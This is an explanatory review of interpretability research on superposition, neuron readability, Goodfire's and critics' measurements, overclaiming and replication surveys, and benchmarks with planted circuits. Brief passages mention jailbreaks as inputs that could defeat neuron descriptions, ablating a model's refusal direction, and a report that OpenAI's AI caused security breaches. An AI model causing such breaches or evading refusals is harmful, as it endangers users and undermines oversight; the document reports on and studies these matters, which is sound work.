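The layer's activations are the sum of the directions for the features in the picture. To read a feature back, a later layer takes the dot product of the activations and that feature's direction, and replaces a negative result with zero.

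| In the picture | Activations | Cars read as | Dogs read as | Boats read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When three features share two neurons, one feature at a time comes through perfectly, two come through at half strength, and three cancel out. Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how rare the features are. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, a car appears with another feature only about 2% of the time, so sharing loses much less than reserving one neuron for cars and the other for dogs, which would lose every boat. But if each feature appears in half of all pictures, a car appears with another feature 75% of the time, and sharing is a poor choice. Larger layers can benefit much more, since a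 space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular.

Neither neuron in this example is easy to interpret. The first goes up for cars and down for dogs and boats, while the second doesn't change for cars but responds differently to dogs and boats. Superposition therefore produces polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes Neel Nanda's point, from his glossary, that a network might have perfectly readable features that don't line up with its neurons. The imaginary chatbot with the refusal direction was such a case. Its two directions, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), are perpendicular, so they didn't overlap, yet both neurons responded to unrelated prompts.

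The same post quotes the toy-models researchers as saying that their best test of whether their tiny networks resembled real ones was to compare their predictions with what people had observed about polysemantic neurons. But those neurons had prompted the hypothesis, so they were a weak test of it. The independent replications by Redwood, DeepMind and others confirmed what the toy networks do, but couldn't show that large ones do the same. In *Superposition Memorization and Double Descent*, the researchers added that they had studied only networks with unlimited training data and too little capacity to fit it.

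The idea reached general readers through Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post that retold the story of the cat and car neuron and explained superposition with an imaginary network of 1,000 neurons. Its readers came away with a memorable picture and some elegant geometry, but professional researchers had little more direct evidence from large networks than they did.

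### Low marks for neurons

Two results from 2023 suggested that few neurons could be interpreted. Bricken's team scored the neurons of a one-layer language model on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used a language model to explain neurons, and about 1.7% of them counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

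*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* describes polysemantic neurons as the roadblock that stopped the original project of tracing circuits neuron by neuron. If superposition was why those neurons were polysemantic, researchers needed a tool that could separate the overlapping features. A sparse autoencoder was a candidate because its dictionary can have many more entries than the layer has neurons.

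The low scores showed that raters with particular tools couldn't describe the neurons in particular models. Either superposition or bad tools could explain that result.

Some researchers kept working on neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in a language model's MLP layers are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features. However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reported that neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, gave explanations that were less complete and harder to understand than those given by *principal components*, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most.

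### What Cammarata found

Cammarata had become pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, and his 26,000-word essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the outlook is much better than he had feared. He calls this a working hypothesis. His evidence comes from InceptionV1, new image models, and language models, and it is stronger for some than for others.

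Cammarata says that no later neuron in the original car circuit reads the combination of dog neurons over which the car feature spreads. He concludes that the network wasn't hiding the car there, and that he and Olah had mistaken ordinary generalisation for something stranger. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure. He has also changed his mind about the cat and car neuron. The news site Newsroom America (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that he now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

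This is close to the explanation that the 2020 article ruled out. Readers then accepted the artificial images as evidence against a shared shape, so they shouldn't accept the V just because one of the same people now sees it. Researchers could test the new account by drawing plain Vs in different sizes and colours, as Cammarata did with curves. If a plain V excites the neuron about as much as a cat does, the new account is probably right.

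Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's late layers were interpretable, which Cammarata blames on the architecture. He thinks its problems made those layers overflow and that weak tools made them look even less interpretable. When he retrained the original design and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they spread into neighbouring concepts rather than unrelated ones.

The retrained image models are better evidence because the rival explanations predict different results for them. Cammarata added later improvements to the architecture while keeping the model's size and training data the same. If superposition had come from a shortage of neurons, the neurons in the last layer should have stayed hard to interpret. Instead, he found 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that neurons in smaller models will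 each respond to more unrelated things, but he found that they responded to broader concepts. A small model might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger model had separate neurons for particular kinds. These results still depend on his judgement of what counts as easy to interpret, although he has put a model online for readers to browse.

### The 90% figure

The most widely quoted estimate is for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. A neuron's positive and negative activations can mean different things, so Cammarata counts each sign separately and calls it a *pole*. In preliminary audits, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

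Cammarata gives several reasons not to rely on the 90% figure. It depends on how far into the weaker activations a researcher looks. A neuron that fires strongly for the *Titanic* fires weakly for sea voyages in general and for steam engines, and the researcher has to decide whether that is one function or three. The tools also make mistakes. One tool listed unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron. The neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next, but the tool missed this because it looked only at earlier words. Cammarata would have preferred not to give a single score, but early reviewers felt lost without one.

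He thinks most of the apparent muddle comes from what he calls *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron comes to detect new patterns related to ones it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would call it polysemantic.

That example is convincing because each step is small and follows from the one before. But a determined researcher can find a chain of small steps between almost any two things. As a control, researchers could show raters strong activations from two randomly chosen neurons as if they came from one, and ask whether that neuron has one main job. If raters often say yes, the 90% figure means much less. That figure also isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, because the models, tools and definitions all differed.

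### Goodfire's measurements

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical companion paper, followed on 10 November. It studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a *mixture-of-experts* model. In such a model, a component called a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons matter at a time. At each step, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and removed the activations of the other 92.2%. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They did not remove any activations from another expert, which runs on every token.

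Setting a near-zero activation to exactly zero changes little, so removing 92.2% of the activations is less drastic than it sounds. The result also doesn't distinguish well between clean neurons and superposition. Superposition works only when features are rare, and a network that spread each rare feature over five of its 10,000 neurons would also have most neurons near zero at any moment. The test shows that few neurons matter for each token, which makes the network easier to study, but it doesn't show that each of those neurons has a clear meaning.

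To test whether neurons were meaningful, the Goodfire team traced which earlier neurons made a given neuron fire and which later ones used its output. They then grouped the neuron's firings into *modes* by the job it was doing. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, and another model used these descriptions in three tests.

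| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Say whether the neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Predict the neuron's activations token by token, and use the predictions in place of the real ones | Repairs 73% of the damage from ablation that could have been repaired |
| Write new text that excites the neuron | Stronger activations than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

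The first test is fairly easy because it uses random text. The description "sport" would do well for a neuron that responds only to tennis, because most random passages aren't about sport. The second test is harder because it requires using the description to predict how strongly the neuron fires, but the 73% applies only when the neuron is highly active. The third test, like the artificial images of curves, covers only the extreme end of a neuron's range.

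The paper also compares neurons with random directions in the activations. This control is useful because a capable agent might describe the texts that activate a random direction just as well as those that activate a neuron.

Tigges and colleagues are more cautious than the title of Cammarata's essay. They say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and their descriptions of neurons work best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%. But they defend the neuron as a useful unit of study, with a few functions that a short description can capture.

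Four days later, testingthewaters (2026) replied on LessWrong with *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, which praised the work but asked which texts the results came from. The post argued that safety researchers care most about how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations, and listed kinds of input on which the descriptions might fail, including new patterns that a model has to learn from its prompt, gibberish, rare tokens that produce odd behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks. The neurons in BERT that seemed to change meaning with the dataset are a good reason to take this seriously. A description that works on ordinary web text could miss what the same neuron does during a jailbreak, which is when an auditor would most want to know.

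### What a neuron adds

A neuron that fires for seemingly unrelated inputs can still have one simple effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", an obvious connection that an automated description of when it fires didn't mention.

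Shone and Dunlap, working in a research programme at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the *residual stream*, the running set of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. A neuron always adds the same pattern, multiplied by its activation. They used the J-lens to translate these patterns into words. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

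They also revisited two other reasons why researchers had given up on neurons. The first was that representations seemed to change from layer to layer, but they found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The second was that a model's knowledge of a fact seems to be scattered across neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually did require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

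This is the most direct test so far of whether neurons bundle unrelated things together, and the result is encouraging. But the 1% figure depends heavily on the J-lens, which describes everything in words the model might produce. If a neuron adds "John" along with something that has no word of its own, the lens may show only "John". Outsiders have also found that a J-lens direction can be broader than its label. For example, a supposed direction for France also changed an answer about Germany.

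In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful. They picked neurons from open-weight models without any extra training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. On detection, neurons are therefore in much the same position as sparse autoencoders, behind simple trained classifiers, but neurons need no extra training.

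### Larger models need more neurons

Goodfire measured sparsity in only one model. On 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported the same kind of measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test capped the rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about 20 times as many for each token. The number of neurons needed rose with model size in all four families of *dense* models, which don't have separate experts.

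| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

inneratom-ai also reconsidered the model that Goodfire had tested. Goodfire's rule left the shared expert whole, and once that expert's neurons are in the count, the rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together would bring the figure down to 12% for the same loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. A simple clustering program that sorted the same tokens made the neurons look almost as selective. That check hasn't reached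 Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token arrives.

The post's title claims more than its data can support. Each of the 286,000 neurons a model uses for a token could still have a clear meaning, and a larger model may represent more information about each token. The study measures how many neurons matter, while Cammarata's main claim is about what they mean, so both could be right. The study does show that readable neurons wouldn't make a large model easy to read. Someone accounting for one token from the largest Gemma 3 model would have to go through 286,000 labels and then explain how those neurons work together.

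### A misread example and a general hypothesis

If Cammarata is right about the car circuit, researchers have lost their best-known example of superposition in a large network. Features still overlap in the toy networks, and they might also overlap in large networks outside the car circuit, so losing this example doesn't disprove superposition.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained transformer that is close to full capacity, but not among its MLP neurons. She thinks overlap everywhere would produce too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. She also argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active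 components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

Simple arithmetic supports Linsefors about the residual stream. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, while its vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. If each token has its own direction, those directions can't all be perpendicular. Her position would also explain why sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream could find something worthwhile even if neurons need no untangling. But her argument is mostly theoretical, and she doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice.

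The studies from October and November each test a different part of the dispute.

| Claim | Evidence so far | What would test it further |
|---|---|---|
| The car circuit wasn't hiding a feature | Cammarata's re-examination | An outside analysis of the same weights |
| InceptionV1's late layers were messy because of its architecture | Cammarata's retrained models | Ratings by people who don't know which version they are seeing |
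| About 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job | Cammarata's preliminary audits | Independent labels, with fake neurons mixed in |
| Only a small share of neurons matters for each token | Tigges and colleagues on one model; inneratom-ai on 23, with larger shares in many | Much larger models |
| Short descriptions predict when a neuron fires | Tigges and colleagues on one model | Jailbreaks and other unusual inputs |
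| A neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once | Shone and Dunlap, using the J-lens | A method that doesn't depend on the vocabulary |
| Large networks don't use superposition anywhere | None of these studies | Direct tests of the residual stream |

No one has independently tested the 90% figure yet. Goodfire's companion paper comes closest, but it used another model and counted modes instead of main jobs. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to check the figure.

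### The critics and the company

The essay drew extravagant praise, with one researcher calling it a major moment in the history of science. Newsroom America reports objections from several other well-known researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall situation much.

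Potts was commenting in October, before the November measurements, and "hunch" slightly understates the evidence from the retrained image models. His second point has held up better, since knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how thousands of them produce an answer. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could therefore both be roughly right, because a person could know what most neurons respond to and still have very little idea how the network reaches its answers.

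Cammarata accepts some of this. He says that people have taken his claims too far, that he isn't offering a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He also thinks the AI safety community could use some hope.

Goodfire has much to gain if people believe Cammarata. Its business depends on making models understandable, and a model with readable neurons is a much better prospect than one that needs untangling first. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken with the start-up several times while their staff tried to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches over the summer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research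 that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks.

The commercial ties don't make the measurements wrong, and the most important ones concern open-weight models that anyone can download. inneratom-ai took only 18 days to publish a different count for the model Goodfire had used. But the ties do make the supporting evidence less independent. Even Shone and Dunlap's study comes from Anthropic, one of Goodfire's backers.

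The ties matter more where outsiders can't check the work. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Goodfire will need these rules because OpenAI had recently considered buying it.

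## Surveys of the literature and the work of reviewers

The car circuit is only one case, and critics and admirers of interpretability could easily find others that support their views. Measuring how often papers claim too much requires choosing a set of papers and judging them all by the same rules. Two groups tried this in 2026, though neither counted how many findings are true.

### How often the wording outruns the method

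Joshi and colleagues turned their ladder of causal claims into a scoring system and applied it to 186 claims from 50 papers. The papers date from 2021 to 2026 and include conference papers, workshop papers and preprints. The researchers picked the papers to cover the main methods, not at random, and haven't published the list.

Each claim got one score for what its method can show and another for what its wording asserts.

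| Rung | Typical methods | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correlation | Probes, texts that activate an autoencoder feature | "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| 2. Intervention | Ablation, patching, steering | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Tests that a component is necessary or a mechanism unique | "encodes", "stores", "the circuit" |

The gap is the wording's score minus the method's score, or zero if the wording scores lower. A paper might report that removing the refusal direction led to fewer refusals. Its gap is zero if it says the direction "mediates" refusal, and one rung if it says the model "stores" refusal there. If the only evidence were a probe, "stores" would have a gap of two rungs.

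Read literally, 99 of the 185 claims that could be scored (53.5%) went beyond their methods, 76 by one rung and 23 by two. The rate was about 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain it. The rate averaged 64% in papers on circuits and 35% in papers on practical applications, which tend to report whether a tool works rather than what the model "computes".

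Claude Opus 4.5 did the scoring by reading each paper, extracting the claims and applying a codebook whose definitions and worked examples people had reviewed. The team arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers, and 84% needed no correction. But when seven language models scored all the claims again from a fixed prompt, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. Opus 4.5 gave 42% this time, about 12 points lower than before. All seven models agreed on the wording's rung for about a third of the claims. The share with a gap should therefore be reported no more precisely than "roughly half".

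The word "encodes" shows why the models had trouble. The codebook puts it on the top rung, but a checklist for authors in the same appendix gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a correlational claim. A researcher who trains a probe and writes that a layer encodes refusal has therefore followed the checklist but overstated the result by two rungs under the codebook. Joshi and colleagues tried a more lenient count that excused 12 claims whose gap depended only on a conventional verb or the word "the", which lowered the rate to 47%.

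They warn readers not to treat any of these figures as an error rate. For example, one paper in their sample says it "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm, a stronger claim than its method supports, but several groups have replicated its findings.

Joshi and colleagues collected data on whether overstated claims replicate less often than careful ones. They searched later papers, software issue pages, forum posts and authors' corrections for attempts to repeat each of 186 claims. They scored a successful replication as 0, a partial one as 0.5 and a failure as 1, and marked claims for which they found no attempt. But they don't report how many claims had any replication attempt or how many attempts succeeded, and they have disabled the part of their analysis script that contains the replication tables and a significance test. Researchers still have no estimate of what share of the field's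 published claims anyone has tried to repeat.

### The assumptions behind a causal claim

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) asked whether papers state what has to be true for their evidence to support a causal claim. For example, a researcher who patches one direction and sees the model's answer change must assume that the patch didn't activate a dormant pathway. They call this an *identification assumption*. The size of the effect is a *validation metric*, and it can be large even if the assumption is false.

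They want interpretability to adopt a habit from economics. An economist who claims that a job training scheme raised wages has to explain why the people who took part are comparable with those who didn't. Other economists may reject the explanation, but it gives them a specific claim to dispute.

One coder examined ten papers, among them *Interpretability in the Wild*, *Towards Monosemanticity* and the paper by Makelov and colleagues on misleading patches. None had a section devoted to its identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five papers offered a validation metric as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required, and three did so with caveats. Only two clearly distinguished the metric from the assumptions, and both were mainly critiques of methods.

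The count of zero is less serious than it sounds, because interpretability papers don't customarily include such a section, and even a careful one would probably lack it. The audit also contains mistakes that a second coder might have caught. It attributes Bricken's features to GPT-2 instead of a one-layer model, and it criticizes *Interpretability in the Wild* for not addressing an objection that Makelov and colleagues raised only later.

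Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers, with two coders who read only titles, abstracts and publication details. They again found no dedicated section, but an abstract doesn't show whether the main text has one. The coders agreed only 57% of the time about how well a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that this strengthens their case, because clear statements would have been easy to recognise. But they could presumably have taken close agreement as support too, so the agreement rate is a weak test of their claim.

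Their basic complaint is still reasonable. Papers on sparse autoencoders assumed that the dictionary recovers the model's own features, and the papers in the audit didn't say so. Patrick Leask's team later found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. If the earlier papers had stated the assumption, readers would have known what to check.

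### Why the social-science figure doesn't transfer

Social scientists have measured a replication rate for their field. For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in Nature in April, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) drew papers at random from 54 journals and tried to repeat their findings with new evidence. Other researchers reviewed the replication plans in advance, and most of the replications were large enough to almost always detect an effect of the original size.

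The teams counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 151 of 274 claims (55.1%) replicated. The rate per paper was 49.3%, counting a paper with half its claims replicated as half a success. The median effect size, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

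The three surveys measured different things, so comparing this with Joshi and colleagues' 53.5% does not show that about half of interpretability is wrong as well.

| Survey | What the researchers counted | How they chose papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Claims with wording stronger than the method allows | To cover the main methods | 53.5% of 185 claims |
| Lin and Liu | Papers with a section on identification assumptions | By hand, from four areas of research | 0 of 10 papers |
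| Tyner and colleagues | Papers with findings that recurred in new evidence | At random, then by which studies teams could carry out | 49.3% of 164 papers |

Neither of the interpretability surveys involved repeating an experiment. Even when a social-science finding replicates, it can still support the wrong conclusion. Tyner and colleagues point out that an original study and its replication may share the same faulty measure. Two laboratories would have this problem if both probed a random network and compared the result only with chance.

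Even a proper replication rate for interpretability would mean something different from one in social science. Social scientists need new participants because people vary, and an effect seen in one group may have been due to chance. A researcher who repeats an ablation on GPT-2 is testing the same model as the original study, so she should get almost the same number unless somebody made a mistake. If she uses another model, she is also testing whether the finding generalises. A single percentage covering both kinds of study would be hard to interpret.

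She would also have to decide what counts as a successful replication. Tyner and colleagues compared 13 measures, which gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate came from checking whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error. The highest came from pooling the old and new data, which makes the original data part of the evidence used to test the original result.

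Interpretability researchers could still choose claims to replicate at random, as the social scientists did. At present they mostly replicate famous claims that somebody is curious about, and less famous claims could replicate more or less often. The social scientists' sample wasn't perfectly random, because which papers they finished depended partly on time and money. Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams began work on 198 and finished 164.

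### Two communities

Reviewers can ask only for the checks they know about, and for several years interpretability researchers were split into two groups that knew about different checks. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace this split in *Mechanistic?*.

By 2016, researchers in natural language processing were looking for linguistic structure inside neural networks. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and ACL, their main conference, added an interpretability track in 2020. Olah's group started with image models. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which researchers increasingly doubted. When his group turned to language models in 2021, researchers in natural language processing were already using probes, attention maps and the analysis of single neurons.

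Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, and often from outside machine learning. Many joined because they worried that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the AI alignment community argued against publishing, in case the findings helped others build dangerous systems. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the newcomers may have mistaken language researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest, when many didn't know what was happening there.

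The newcomers then began submitting to conferences, and language researchers complained on social media that they were reinventing old tools. Nanda's guide to the field, for instance, credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues' 2022 paper, but two other groups had already used it in 2020. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also records the newcomers' reply that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight than earlier work.

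The split probably delayed some useful criticism. By 2019, language researchers had found that a badly designed probe could appear to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and they responded with better baselines and simpler probes. Heap and colleagues reported a comparable result for sparse autoencoders only in 2025. Bricken's team had looked at a random network in 2023, so the lesson wasn't entirely forgotten, but a reviewer who remembered the argument over probes would have routinely asked for a comparison with a random network.

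Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community of language researchers, and much of their evidence for its quarrel with the newcomers consists of tweets. They nevertheless credit the newcomers with the field's popularity. They also describe how language researchers adopted the word "mechanistic" themselves, partly because students and funders liked it. The word can now mean a causal method, any study of a network's internals, membership of a particular community, or interpretability in general, so readers can learn little from the label about what a paper's reviewers checked.

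### Who checks a claim

Conference reviewers judge a paper before publication, usually from the written account. Both papers on the card-shuffling networks passed peer review, although their explanations conflicted. Blaming the reviewers would be unfair, because finding the structure that reconciled the two explanations took another research project.

A company's own researchers can examine its work much more closely than outside reviewers can, because they have the model and the code. Lan and colleagues think work by leading experts benefits from rigorous internal checks. But outsiders don't see which objections the internal reviewers raised or how the authors answered them, and everyone involved works for the company that will publish the result.

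Forum commenters respond later than reviewers but sometimes run their own experiments. Lan and colleagues describe a LessWrong comment in which a researcher re-examined the "Mary and John" circuit using *causal scrubbing*. This method replaces activations in ways that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Only a fraction of the original logit difference remained, though it was somewhat unclear how to interpret the numbers. The test in which Llama failed to notice injected thoughts also appeared as a forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*. Posts like these can be more informative than a referee's report, but someone who downloads the original paper may never see them.

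Researchers who build on a claim also test it, though often only in part. For instance, people could use Meng and colleagues' editing method successfully without learning whether the paper was right about where the model stores facts.

Readers who can't follow the literature may rely on citation counts or forum scores instead. There appears to be no published study of whether either correlates with reliability in interpretability. Citation counts include citations from critics, and forum readers can vote long before anyone has rerun the code. The three papers that Joshi and colleagues used as worked examples of overstatement were all widely cited, so citations don't guarantee careful wording.

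The social-science project offers some indirect evidence. Tyner and colleagues mention only modest correlations between replication and several other signs of credibility. Experts did better and were fairly good at predicting which results would replicate, according to the University of Virginia's *UVA-Led Global Research Team Aims to Understand What Makes Research Findings Credible*. Interpretability researchers could try the same exercise with little effort by recording their predictions before Second Look Research's next round of replications.

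### A proposal for continuous review

Lan and colleagues propose a website that would collect scattered comments, failed experiments and partial replications. Their proposal appeared at ACL in 2026, a sign that the two communities have moved closer. Anyone could post a replication, a negative result or an objection to a single chart, and the discussion would stay open after publication. If the same problem kept appearing, users could propose a guideline, such as testing a method on a random network, and debate it on a page that links to the evidence. The guidelines would stay short and open to revision. Professional auditors could draw on these pages.

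The most original part is a map of which claims depend on which. Each claim would link to the particular experiments, charts and assumptions that support it, whereas an ordinary citation points to a whole paper. If one of these supports failed, software would lower the claim's score and alert everyone following that claim.

Superposition would have suited such a map. Its page might have listed the car circuit, the toy networks and raters' low scores for neurons. Cammarata's reinterpretation of the circuit would then have triggered an alert. More usefully, somebody filling in the page years earlier might have noticed that the original article never identified a later layer that recovered the car feature.

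It's less clear how far the score should have fallen, since the toy networks still behaved as described. Lan and colleagues suggest a form of logic in which statements can be partly true, with weighted rules linking evidence to conclusions. They stress that the scores are only suggestions, and that researchers who disagree about what a claim depends on could keep separate maps. This caution is necessary because the inputs would often be guesses by users or language models, and a score of 0.73 would look much more reliable than those guesses.

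Lan and colleagues also worry that a study could pass a checklist and give readers "a false sense of rigor". Their worked example shows how easily this could happen. Auditors examine an imaginary study of a model that reads patients' symptoms and flags possible heart attacks. They define the task, inspect the prompts, check the baselines and reproduce the main charts without finding a problem. At the eighth step, without which the study would have passed, they notice that it measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When they compare the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect.

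Lan and colleagues have also built a small tool in which a language model reads an explanation of a circuit and checks whether it contains evidence for each guideline. An author could satisfy such a tool with a few well-placed sentences. MechEvalAgent agreed with human judges far less often when it couldn't run the code, so a tool that only reads is unlikely to be a reliable auditor. Lin and Liu's compulsory section on assumptions has the same weakness. They accept that it could become boilerplate, and say that conferences should tell reviewers to look for substance. Reviewers would then have to rely on the same judgement that the section was supposed to help.

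The other obstacle is finding people to do the work. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that checking small parts of other people's papers brings little prestige and takes time away from publishing new ones. They propose public profiles that would list a researcher's reviews, replications and negative results, much as programmers use GitHub pages to show their skills. This would help only if employers and supervisors took the profiles seriously. Distill's founders also hoped to win recognition for good explanations, but its volunteers burned out.

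The website has no users yet, and its design could easily attract only one of the two communities. Lan and colleagues describe it as something like LessWrong with extra functions, and the newcomers were already talking on LessWrong while the language researchers mostly weren't. Users could also choose to see only the opinions of verified experts. Someone would have to decide who counts as an expert on autoencoders, and in 2023 the two communities would probably have chosen different people.

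Paying for replications may work better than profiles. Tyner and colleagues completed replications for 164 papers in a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, and Second Look Research does something similar through fellowships on a much smaller scale. If a funder paid for replications of even 50 interpretability papers drawn at random, the field would have its first real estimate of its replication rate, and Lan and colleagues could publish the results on their website.

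## Tests with known answers: planted behaviours and blind audits

A funded programme of replications wouldn't resolve the experimenter's regress, because the teams still wouldn't know what the networks contain. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a network around a known mechanism, or training a known behaviour into a model, and counting how often a method finds it. They can then test the method without first having to trust its output. But planted mechanisms and behaviours may be easier or harder to find than the ones that matter.

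### Networks built from known programs

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose operations match things a transformer can do, so the finished network has a known circuit. Compiled weights don't look much like trained ones. To make more natural weights for InterpBench, a collection of test networks, a new transformer is trained to carry out the same computation with the same circuit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes both steps and reports training 30 more networks this way to add to the collection, but only 8 passed its check.

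When the correct answer is known, researchers can see what kinds of mistakes a method makes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested three methods on 16 InterpBench networks and found that 72–81% of the errors were missed connections rather than false ones. If that holds for larger models, a published circuit is more likely to leave out real connections than to include false ones.

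*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a common benchmark that combines one network of this kind with four ordinary language models. In its first track, methods rank a model's connections by their importance to a task, such as completing the sentence about John and Mary. On the network with the known circuit, the score is the probability that a real connection ranks above a false one. The best method scored 0.81. It estimates the effect of patching each connection from gradients taken at several steps between the two runs. Actually patching every connection scored 0.28, worse than a random ranking, although the same method ranked first on GPT-2 Small, whose true circuit is unknown.

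Mueller and colleagues suggest that real patching had too few examples because it runs so slowly, and that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many are removed at once. Evidence from one network is weak, but a method can evidently look excellent when the right answer is unknown and still do badly when tested against a known one.

For the ordinary models, MIB can only measure how much of the model's behaviour a circuit reproduces. Its measure, *f*, works like the patching score for a single attention head. It is 0 if the circuit restores none of the model's preference for the right answer and 1 if it restores all of it. MIB calculates *f* for circuits of many sizes and combines the results into two scores. The first favours a high *f*, and the second favours an *f* close to 1. A circuit with an *f* of 1.5 prefers the right answer more strongly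 than the model does, so it does well on the first score but has an error of 0.5 on the second.

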